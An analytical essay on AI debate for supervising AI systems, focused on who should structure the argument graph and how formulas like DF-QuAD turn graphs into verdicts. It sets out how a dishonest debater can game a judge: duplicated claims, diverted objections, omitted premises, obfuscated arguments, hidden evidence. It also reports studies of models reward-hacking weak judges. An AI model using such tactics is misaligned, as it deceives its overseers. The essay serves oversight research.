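# Who should write the argument graph in an AI debate: the debaters, the judge or a neutral extractor

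## What has to be decided when a debate becomes an argument graph

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work a person cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train such systems. The judge's decision sets a zero-sum reward, so each debater gains by finding flaws in the other's case. Researchers also use "debate" for a group of models that discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. To distinguish the two, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls the kind with a judge "judge-mediated".

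Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements until the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. All the reasons for and against each destination form a tree far too large to show anyone. The debate follows one path through that tree until it reaches a statement the judge can assess. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments to win.

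All of this assumes the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one known threat, the obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges picked the right answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical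 significance.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length.

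A judge who favours long critiques is responding to the form of an argument. One possible remedy is to remove the prose and give the judge, or a formula, only the claims and how they bear on each other. But the resulting graph also has a form, which somebody has to choose.

### The decisions in drawing a graph

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. An argument graph draws such structures as a diagram. Each node is a claim, and each edge marks support or attack from one claim to another. The root claim is the node that states the answer in dispute. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) also gives every claim a base strength, a number from 0 to 1 for how credible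 the claim is before counting attacks and supports. Such a graph is attractive because a reader can trace a verdict back to particular claims and numbers, and can contest it by changing them.

The same text can produce different argument graphs. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) present a system that turns written arguments into graphs in twelve steps, eight of them optional. They note that arguments "can be represented in multiple ways". Switching an optional step on or off can change the graph, and either choice is defensible.

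A very small debate is enough to show the choices. Alice says a bridge is safe because it passed a load test. Bob replies that the test used a different grade of steel.

Somebody has to decide where each claim begins and ends. Alice's sentence contains at least two claims, that the bridge is safe and that it passed a test. If Alice had added the date of the test and the weight of the lorries, those details could stay inside the claim about the test or become claims of their own. Pirozelli and colleagues include a step that merges components that paraphrase each other or elaborate the same point. They find it useful for long arguments and suggest skipping it when the analyst wants fine detail. But Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues point out in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* that when two similar arguments become one node, an attack on a detail that only one of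 them contained hits both.

Whoever draws the graph also has to decide how to word each claim. A claim taken out of a conversation has to make sense alone, so they replace "it" with "the bridge" and fill in whatever else the speaker left to context. Alice's support could become "The bridge passed a load test" or "A load test showed that the bridge can carry its traffic". Bob's point contradicts the second version but not the first, since the test took place and the bridge did pass. A rewording that looks harmless therefore determines what Bob can attack before anyone has drawn an edge.

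Each edge needs a direction, a target and a sign. Argumentation theorists distinguish two kinds of attack, which Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate with a wet lawn. Someone argues that the lawn is wet, so it rained. "The lawn isn't wet" is a rebuttal, which denies the premise. "The sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut, which accepts the premise but blocks the step to the conclusion. Bob's point about the steel is an undercut, because Bob accepts the test result but denies that it is much evidence about this bridge. A graph whose edges run only from claim to claim has no natural place for an undercut, so someone must attach Bob's point to the test, the root or both. Pirozelli and colleagues avoid this by inserting an empty node into the inference and aiming the attack at that node. A formula that requires a base strength for every node would then need one for the empty node too.

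Whoever writes the graph must also decide whether two premises are independent reasons for a conclusion or are linked, so that they count only together. For example, "the test load was 40 tonnes" and "no vehicle on this road exceeds 40 tonnes" are linked, because each gives little support on its own to the claim that the bridge is safe.

Each claim also needs a base strength. Freedman and colleagues ask a language model to assign these strengths and concede that doing so is "quite subjective"; they expect that human scores for a single argument would vary widely too. Scoring can be a separate job from drawing the graph, but the wording chosen for the graph affects the scores, because a modest version of Alice's supporting argument is easier to believe than an ambitious one.

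The remaining choice is what to leave out and what to add that nobody said. Any graph drops greetings, asides and repetitions, and a claim can be lost along with them. Speakers also leave premises unstated. In one worked example, Pirozelli and colleagues graph a two-sentence argument about a college that passes weak students to keep their fees. Their graph has eight claims, two of which appear nowhere in the text. In the bridge debate, the unstated premise is that a test on one grade of steel applies to a bridge built from another. Adding that premise to the graph would give Bob's point a clear claim to attack.

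Whoever decides which claims enter the graph, how they are worded and how they are linked has what can be called structuring authority. The debaters could have it, each submitting a graph of its own case or building one move by move during the debate. The judge could have it, drawing a graph from the debaters' prose before reaching a decision. Or an extractor could have it, a third model that argues for neither side and converts the prose into a graph.

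### How a formula turns the graph into a verdict

A gradual semantics is a formula that computes each claim's final strength from its base strength and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. A common one is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) to remove abrupt jumps in the scores produced by an earlier formula. Rago and colleagues explain in an extended abstract that, under the earlier formula, a claim with very strong attackers and no supporter could score 0, and adding one very weak supporter could raise its score to a fairly high value.

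The calculation starts with the claims that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their base strengths, and works towards the root. For each claim, take every attacker, subtract its strength from 1, and multiply the results together. Do the same for the supporters. If there are no attackers, or no supporters, the product in question is 1. Subtracting the supporters' product from the attackers' product gives a number g between −1 and 1:

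g = [product of (1 − strength) over the attackers] − [product of (1 − strength) over the supporters]

For a claim with base strength b, the final strength is then

b + (1 − b) × g, if g is positive

b + b × g, if g is negative

and simply b if g is 0. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, write the formula in much this form. A positive g moves the claim up by that fraction of its distance from 1, and a negative g moves it down by that fraction of its distance from 0. Multiplying keeps the forces within bounds: two attackers of strength 0.6 leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a combined force of 0.84, where adding them would have given 1.2.

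When b is 0.5, both cases reduce to 0.5 + 0.5 × g, as Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*. To get a yes-or-no verdict, Freedman and colleagues call the root claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

### One bridge, five graphs

The root claim, that the bridge is safe, gets a base strength of 0.5 so that the graph starts neutral. Alice's load test gets 0.8 and Bob's point about the steel gets 0.6.

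Suppose first that Bob's point attacks the test. The test has one attacker and no supporters, so its g is (1 − 0.6) − 1 = −0.6, and the test falls to 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.32. The root has no attackers and one supporter, the test at 0.32, so its g is 1 − (1 − 0.32) = 0.32, and the root rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66. The table shows the calculations for this graph and four others.

| How the graph treats Bob's point | Final strength of the test | g at the root | Final strength of the root |
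|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks the test | 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.32 | 1 − (1 − 0.32) = 0.32 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66 |
| It attacks the root | 0.8 | (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.20 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 |
| It attacks both | 0.32 | (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.32) = −0.28 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.28) = 0.36 |
| The graph omits it | 0.8 | 1 − (1 − 0.8) = 0.80 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90 |
| The test appears twice, and it attacks one copy | 0.32 and 0.8 | 1 − (1 − 0.32) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.864 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.864 = 0.93 |

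The results range from 0.36 to 0.93 only because the graph is drawn differently from row to row. The test, the objection and the three base strengths stay the same, and no new evidence is added. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) notes that DF-QuAD always returns the same answer for a fixed graph and fixed base strengths, so the variation isn't random either.

With a threshold of 0.5, the bridge is unsafe only in the graph where Bob's point attacks both the test and the root. That graph is also the most fragile, because an optional step in Pirozelli and colleagues' system would reverse its verdict. The step deletes any direct edge between two claims that an indirect path already connects, treating such edges as clutter. Here it would delete the edge from Bob's point to the root, because a path already runs through the test, and the root would go from 0.36 to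 0.66. Freedman and colleagues rule out the double attack by allowing each claim only one path to the root. But their rule alone wouldn't stop someone from entering Bob's point as two nodes with the same text, one attacking the test and one attacking the root, and the root would again be 0.36.

The graph in which Bob's point attacks only the test looks the most faithful. If his point is certain, with a strength of 1, this attack drops the test to 0 and returns the root to 0.5, where it would be if nobody had run a test. That seems a fair reading of an undercut, because Bob has shown that the test is uninformative, which is no evidence that the bridge will fall down. If the point attacks only the root, the root ends at 0.40, and if it attacks both, the root ends at 0. Still, an engineer might reply that an untested grade of steel is a reason for worry in its own right, and then an edge to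 the root is defensible as well. The transcript doesn't settle this, since Bob never said which he meant.

The result is odder with two copies of the test in the graph, because Alice ends up at 0.93, higher than the 0.90 she would get with one copy if Bob had never spoken. The copy that Bob's point doesn't attack raises the root to 0.90 on its own, and the attacked copy still adds a little. Even if his point attacked both copies, the root would end at 0.77, well above the 0.66 it gets with a single attacked copy. Copies can also be worded differently. "The bridge passed a load test" and "the bridge carried its rated load under trial" could easily enter a graph as two reasons.

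Amgoud and David (2021) give a case of this kind in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, where "better living standards for all" and "improving quality of life" both count as reasons for lowering taxes. They argue that a formula that ignores the overlap will evaluate arguments inaccurately. Amgoud and colleagues had earlier designed formulas that discount the redundant part. DF-QuAD has no such discount, and to use a formula that has one, somebody must also supply a score for how similar two claims are.

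The values in the table are specific to DF-QuAD. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) compares it with two other formulas and finds that under DF-QuAD a single attacker or supporter with a strength near 1 almost completely decides the result, whatever the target's base strength. One of the alternatives, quadratic energy, subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' and dampens the effect of small differences. It gives the root strengths of 0.63, 0.52, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.83, in the table's order. The spread is narrower and the double attack now ends in a virtual tie, but the five graphs keep the same ranking, so the result still depends on how the graph is drawn.

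### A judge who reads the graph without a formula

The problem remains when a human or a model judges the graph by impression instead of by formula. The judge still sees either one reason for safety or two, and still sees Bob's arrow pointing to either the test or the root. If the graph omits Bob's point and the judge has no transcript, the judge cannot weigh it. Unlike DF-QuAD, a careful judge may notice that two supports are the same test in different words, or recognise that Bob's point bears on the inference wherever the arrow ends. But judges may not notice, and Amgoud and colleagues concede that repeating an argument can be an effective strategy in some debates.

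There is a little evidence on how much a graph sways a model that reads it. Han and colleagues generated arguments for predicting the outcomes of real debates, court cases and Wikipedia deletion discussions. They compared a model that read only the arguments with one that also saw the edges and strength scores. With two layers of arguments, the model was right 73.9% of the time with text alone and 75.1% with the graph. With one layer, it was right 75.1% of the time with text alone and 74.8% with the graph. DF-QuAD, in a version that also weights the edges, reached 78.4% on the two-layer graphs. Adding the graph barely changed the model's average accuracy, which might suggest that the model made little use of the edges. But individual verdicts may have changed in both directions and cancelled out in the average. The study also compared a graph with no graph, whereas the bridge example compares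 two different graphs of the same exchange.

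## The case for letting the debaters declare the structure, and how they can abuse it

Debaters know what they meant by their arguments, so they can show it in the graph. In the bridge debate, it was unclear from the transcript whether Bob's point about the steel only cancelled the load test or was a reason for worry in its own right. Bob knows which he meant and can show it by where he draws the arrow.

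However, *Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between people, points out that even an honest debater may have to give an argument whose structure differs from the reasoning behind it. An expert often relies on intuitions and shortcuts, and has to justify them to the judge or give a longer argument without them. A declared graph therefore shows the case the debater prepared for the judge, which may not be how the debater reached its conclusion.

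### Who has to find the breakdown

Several proposals for supervising AI assume that people can handle a hard question by breaking it into easier ones, an idea called factored cognition. A comment under Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question correctly or break it into subquestions and combine their answers correctly. The weak version says only that a suitable tree of subquestions exists. The person must be able to check the answer at every leaf and, at every higher node, that the answer follows if the answers below it are right, and must never approve a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

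Iterated amplification, in which a person divides up the question and AI systems answer the parts, needs the strong version. Debate needs only the weak version, plus debaters capable enough to find the tree, so it requires less of the human and more of the AI. This is probably the best reason to let debaters declare the structure, since a judge who has to draw the graph does some of the work that debate was meant to remove.

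The same comment describes how an honest debater would play. At a leaf, the debater states the answer and says the judge can verify it. Anywhere else, the debater lists the subquestions with their answers and says the overall answer follows. The opponent has to dispute one of the subanswers or concede, and each dispute moves the debate one level down. If the tree is finite, the debate ends at a leaf, where the judge sides with the honest debater.

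The judge has to provisionally accept every subanswer that no debater disputes. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes this as strange behaviour for a human judge, because it means assuming that at least one debater is honest. Demski would rather have the judge weigh each claim on its merits, and accepts that debate might then work on fewer problems.

### Arguments too large to write out

A graph that grows move by move can handle an argument that nobody could write down in full. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^50 (about a thousand trillion). Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 50 rounds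 they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The complete tree has about a thousand trillion leaves, but the debaters have declared only about a hundred nodes.

Irving and colleagues prove a formal version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer with unlimited time can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debate, the same judge could settle only problems simple enough to solve directly.

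A reader of *Debate update* asked why the debaters shouldn't first write out their whole arguments in language the judge understands, so that each could quote the other's text and point to any unsupported step. Barnes replied that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down, which would limit debate to the complexity class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, supplies a written proof of reasonable length. Arthur, who has limited time but may flip coins to decide what to check, judges whether it is sound. PSPACE contains all of MA, and complexity theorists expect it to contain much more. Barnes still called the suggestion good and close to how debate would probably run in practice.

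Requiring each debater to submit a complete graph before the debate is the same requirement in another form. It makes the structure easier to inspect, but it excludes every argument too big to submit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A debater defending a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. If the graph can grow during the debate, the debater needs to explain only the function the critic questions.

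However, the PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always tell which half of the primes contains the error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we should trust only conclusions in MA. If they are right, building the graph move by move may save the judge's time without letting debate reliably settle more questions.

### Committing to an answer and committing to a graph

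A debater who has declared a position cannot quietly switch to another when an objection arises. Irving and colleagues tested a simple kind of commitment in 2018 on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. The debaters were search programs that saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit, and the other tried to mislead the judge.

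In one version of the experiment, the liar won if the judge named any wrong digit, so it could switch digits as pixels appeared. In the other, the liar had to commit to a false digit before the first move. Commitment raised the honest debater's win rate from 59.7% to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 74.4% to 88.9% with six, even though the experimenters let the liar try all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

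That commitment was much simpler than a graph. The liar committed only to one of ten labels, with no claims to word or links to draw, and could not lie about the pixels. A graph would fix a debater's reasons as well as the answer, which the same logic suggests would give a liar fewer ways to escape. But the debater would also design the graph, which gives a dishonest debater new ways to mislead.

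### Framing the bridge to win

Suppose Alice declares the graph of the bridge debate, DF-QuAD computes the verdict, and Alice cares only about winning. When Bob's point about the steel attacked a single load test, the root ended at 0.66. She can improve on that in several ways without saying anything false about the bridge.

She can enter the same test repeatedly in different words. Entering it twice already helped her, and with five paraphrases the root reaches 0.93 even if Bob attaches his objection to every one, compared with 0.90 for a single test that nobody attacked.

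Alice can also divert Bob's objection to a claim where it does no harm. She adds a claim that the tested steel matches the bridge's steel, gives it a base strength of 0.5, and draws it as a support for the test. Bob's point plainly contradicts this claim, so he would naturally attack it. His attack cuts the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.2, but the claim still supports the test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.84 and leaving the root at 0.92. Even if Bob's point were certain, it would only reduce the new claim to 0 and return the root to 0.90.

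A debater can also abuse the structure by leaving out a premise. If Alice never states that a test on one grade of steel applies to another, she can reply to Bob that the test did take place and the bridge did pass. A rule that forces her to state the premise may not help Bob. If she enters it as a separate support for the root, again at 0.5, Bob's attack reduces it to 0.2 and the root still ends at 0.92, as before. Bob's objection has its proper effect only if the graph links the premise to the test so that neither counts without the other, and DF-QuAD can't express such a link.

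Wording is harder to quantify. Alice could write that engineers certified the bridge after a full load test. If the certificate exists, a scorer may rate the claim highly, although the word "certified" leaves out whether the test was relevant to this steel. Bob could write that the testers used the wrong steel, where "wrong" assumes that the difference in grade matters.

Bob can also lower the root to 0.36 by drawing edges from the same point to both the test and the root. So if each debater draws its own edges, their distortions won't necessarily cancel out. The verdict may depend on which debater is better at exploiting the formula, which has nothing to do with the steel.

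### What happened when people declared the structure

These calculations show what a debater could gain, but not how often real debaters would try it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, provides some evidence about behaviour from debates between people, held at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters understood the physics problems and the judges did not. One problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse one by any available means. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

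Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and moved the discussion away from their weak points. Barnes and colleagues also saw that the dishonest side often took control of the debate by "breaking down the problem in the wrong way" and then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a framework than when they built their own case.

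The team responded by making both debaters declare their structure. In each round, the two sides simultaneously supported their positions with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters. Each then objected to particular claims or to the overall structure of the opponent's argument. The opponent could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the topic of the next round, and whoever won the final round won the debate. To avoid rules that worked only in favourable conditions, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

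This is close to a debater-declared argument graph, though a judge decided the last round and no formula calculated strengths. An objection to the structure serves as an undercut. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had given such objections a fixed place by adding a question to every argument: given all the claims in this round, which answer is better? An honest debater who accepted each claim but thought that together they implied something misleading could make that question the topic of the next round. Bob could raise his point about the steel there.

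The new structure exposed a problem with ambiguous wording. In another physics problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. If it means the ice alone, the displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that water spills over. If it means the ice and the air, an increase would make water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack. Honest debaters could try to explain the switch within their character limit, but judges didn't reliably follow the explanation.

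Barnes and colleagues answered this with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, taken from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If it says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The rules allow about ten attempts at a question, and the questioner chooses which answer to show.

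People can't be copied, so the team approximated the rule by letting the debate go back to an earlier round whenever an answer surprised the opponent. The method seemed to help in several practical examples. In theory, it extends debate beyond PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues worried about how the method would behave in machine learning, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to the opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. They suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

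Letting the debaters write the graph makes cross-examination more effective. Bob can ask a copy of Alice what she meant by a claim she wrote and hold her to the answer, whereas if someone else wrote the claim, Alice can say that the wording misrepresents her.

### Obfuscated arguments

The fixes for evasion and ambiguity didn't stop a dishonest debater from choosing a breakdown in which nobody could find the error. Barnes and Christiano found they could construct such obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and had no solution.

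They explain the method with an example in which a debater must defend a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated claim A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these two statements is false. Either A is false, or A is true and doesn't imply F. The opponent knows that one statement is false but has no better than an even chance of picking it. The debater can then defend each statement with two more in the same way, which gives four statements, still with exactly one false. After ten steps in total there are 1,024 statements, and a randomly chosen one has less than a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

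In a natural-language debate, the debater looks for a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After doing this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who insists it contains an error, and step after step that turns out to be fine. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest answers to two physics questions, each with around 30 nodes and less than half the tree expanded. The biggest disagreement over a final claim was between a debater who was about 100% sure and one who was 96% sure. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least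 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

A formula won't necessarily catch an error that the judge misses, and DF-QuAD does especially badly. If F has a base strength of 0.5 and the two statements that supposedly establish it each support it at 0.5, F ends at 0.875, although it is certainly false. If the debater then splits each of those statements into two new ones with a base strength of 0.75, F rises above 0.999. DF-QuAD treats statements that support a claim only in combination as independent reasons for it, so the argument gets stronger as the debater makes the error harder to find.

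Multiplying the strengths of linked statements would avoid this. Two statements at 0.5 give 0.25, and 1,024 statements that each have a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true give about 0.37, so both arguments would fail a threshold of 0.5. But an honest argument with 1,024 correct steps would also fail if the judge gave each step the same 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true.

Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater would often fail to persuade the judge that the breakdown itself is suspicious, because the reasons may be hard to put into words. A physicist may feel from long experience that an approach will make a problem messy, but have no argument for this that a layperson could check.

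### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address obfuscated arguments with a protocol that gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks the question down and chooses which part to examine. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. In argument graph terms, Alice chooses the nodes and Bob sets their strengths.

A debate goes as follows:

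1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question and Bob states a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice receives a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice breaks the claim into a fixed number of subclaims. A rule known to everyone says which combinations of true and false subclaims would make the claim true.
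4. Bob states a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule gives the result for the claim. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities disagree with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
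6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.
7. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the random draw, and Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

In the bridge debate, Bob might start by putting the chance that the bridge is safe at 0.3. Alice says this is too low and offers two subclaims: the test load was heavier than any traffic, and the tested steel was no stronger than the bridge's own. Under the rule, the bridge is safe if both are true. If Bob assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and treats them as independent, he implies a 0.72 chance that the bridge is safe, and Alice earns a reward proportional to the difference of 0.42. To stay consistent with 0.3, he could keep the load claim at 0.9 and give the steel claim a probability of only one third. Alice would then choose the steel claim, and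 if the judge found it true, she would earn a reward for the remaining error of two thirds.

Bob's joint probabilities also let him deal with an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false and that each has a one in ten chance of being false, while still being sure that the main claim is false. When Alice picks a subclaim, it will usually be true, but Bob has already given it a 90% chance, so she gains little. In the original kind of debate, Bob lost if he could not find the flaw, whereas here Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

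Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice in the protocol can secure a minimum average reward whatever Bob does, provided she can answer all her own subclaims and her breakdown is stable. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward close to a limit proportional to how often her answers are correct. This Bob needs only limited computation beyond Alice's own. So if training finds the best strategy for Alice, given that Bob always responds well to it, she will answer correctly almost all the time.

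Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. A breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its subclaims, a one in ten chance of error in each can make it false every time, so ρ is 10.

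The protocol will reject some correct arguments because no stable breakdown of them is available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may be of this kind, and that debaters could submit those to a proof checker instead. The protocol needs stability only to guarantee that an honest Alice can win. Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice when her argument is unstable. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision repairs the proof by using the overall probability of error in each subclaim.

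The guarantees have other limits. Bob's computation grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each step. One factor in the bound is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten, so each step in a practical graph could have only a few. The results concern average rewards over many questions, so any single debate may still end in the wrong verdict. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so whether ordinary training would find him is an empirical question.

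For the bridge, the biggest gap is probably the rule for when the subclaims make the claim true. The theorem takes this rule as given, so Alice cannot misstate how her subclaims bear on the conclusion. In a debate in ordinary language, that is often what the debaters disagree about. The protocol also has no counterarguments. Bob could lower a probability to show his doubts about the load test, but he could not add the point about the steel to the graph himself.

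### When hiding an argument doesn't pay

Game theorists have studied the related question of whether people who want to win have any reason to reveal all their arguments. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) treats the procedure for evaluating arguments as the rules of a game. Each participant holds some arguments and decides which to reveal. The rules are strategy-proof if revealing everything is at least as good for each participant as any alternative, whatever the others do.

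Their graphs contain attacks but no supports or strengths. A method called grounded semantics decides which arguments to accept. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then rejects whatever those arguments attack. It sets both groups aside and repeats the process with what is left. When no unattacked arguments remain, it rejects the rest.

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (2009), consider participants who each want a particular argument accepted. The bridge can illustrate their first example, a chain of four arguments. Alice wants to establish that the bridge is safe. Bob attacks this by saying that an inspection found cracks. A contractor attacks Bob's argument by saying that the inspectors looked at a different bridge. Alice also knows that the inspection report carries this bridge's number, a fact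 that attacks the contractor's argument.

If Alice reveals the number, the contractor's argument fails, Bob's argument stands and the bridge is not safe. If she keeps quiet, the contractor's argument defeats Bob's and Alice wins. Hiding the number helps Alice because one of her own arguments works against her main claim through a chain of attacks. Any chain with an odd number of attacks has this effect, because each attack reverses the effect of the one before.

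Rahwan and colleagues prove that participants never gain by hiding arguments if none of them holds an argument that attacks their own main claim, directly or indirectly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a participant may have another argument that counteracts the attack. Rahwan and Larson had earlier shown that, for participants who want as many of their arguments accepted as possible, revealing everything is the best strategy if and only if none of a participant's arguments defeats another of them, directly or indirectly.

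An AI debater could easily break these conditions, because a system that knows a subject well will usually know some evidence against the answer it has to defend. The opponent provides some protection. If both debaters are copies of the same model, Bob also knows about the report's number and can reveal it himself. Hiding evidence is more useful when the other debater doesn't have it.

Inventing arguments is harder to rule out. Rahwan and Larson assumed an outside verifier who catches anyone doing it. Rahwan and colleagues drop the verifier and add a second condition: no argument that a participant doesn't hold can defend that participant's main claim, directly or through a chain of other arguments. Most real debates will fail this condition, because somebody could always make up a new defence.

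*Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) studies collusion between participants and spying on an opponent's arguments. Argumentation under grounded semantics resists both in a sense similar to how some voting systems resist manipulation, which is by making a successful manipulation computationally hard to work out. Such resistance may be less reassuring when the participants are powerful AI systems, since a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in many actual cases.

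None of these strategy-proofness theorems covers false edges. Rahwan and colleagues fix in advance which arguments attack which, and participants choose only which arguments to put forward. A participant can hide the report's number or invent a second inspection, but cannot misstate what Bob's argument attacks. The theorems therefore give Alice no reason to draw the arrow from Bob's point about the steel to the load test if drawing it to a harmless side branch would help her more.

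## The case for the judge building the structure, and the load it puts on the judge

Both debaters argue in prose, and the judge turns their arguments into a graph, then applies a formula such as DF-QuAD or weighs the graph without one. Because the judge draws the arrows, Alice can't divert Bob's point about the steel to a harmless side branch.

The main reason to have the judge build the graph is that the judge has no stake in who wins. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ranked judges only on accuracy and speed. Judges assigned probabilities to two answers and scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct one, minus 0.05 for every extra round of debate. A judge who finished at 90% on the correct answer lost about 0.15 points before the deduction for rounds, and one who finished at 50% lost a full point. Each debater's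 score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave that debater's answer, whether or not it was true. Under such a rule, a judge who left Bob's point out of the graph would usually hurt their own score, whereas Alice would improve hers by leaving it out.

Drawing the graph also forces the judge to work out what the argument is. Someone reading the bridge debate can agree that Bob's objection weakens Alice's case without deciding how. A judge who draws the objection as an arrow has to choose whether it points to the load test or to the claim that the bridge is safe. The judge may notice that neither target is quite right, which could lead to the premise Alice left unstated. The finished graph records how the judge understood the debate, so another reader can find where the judge went wrong.

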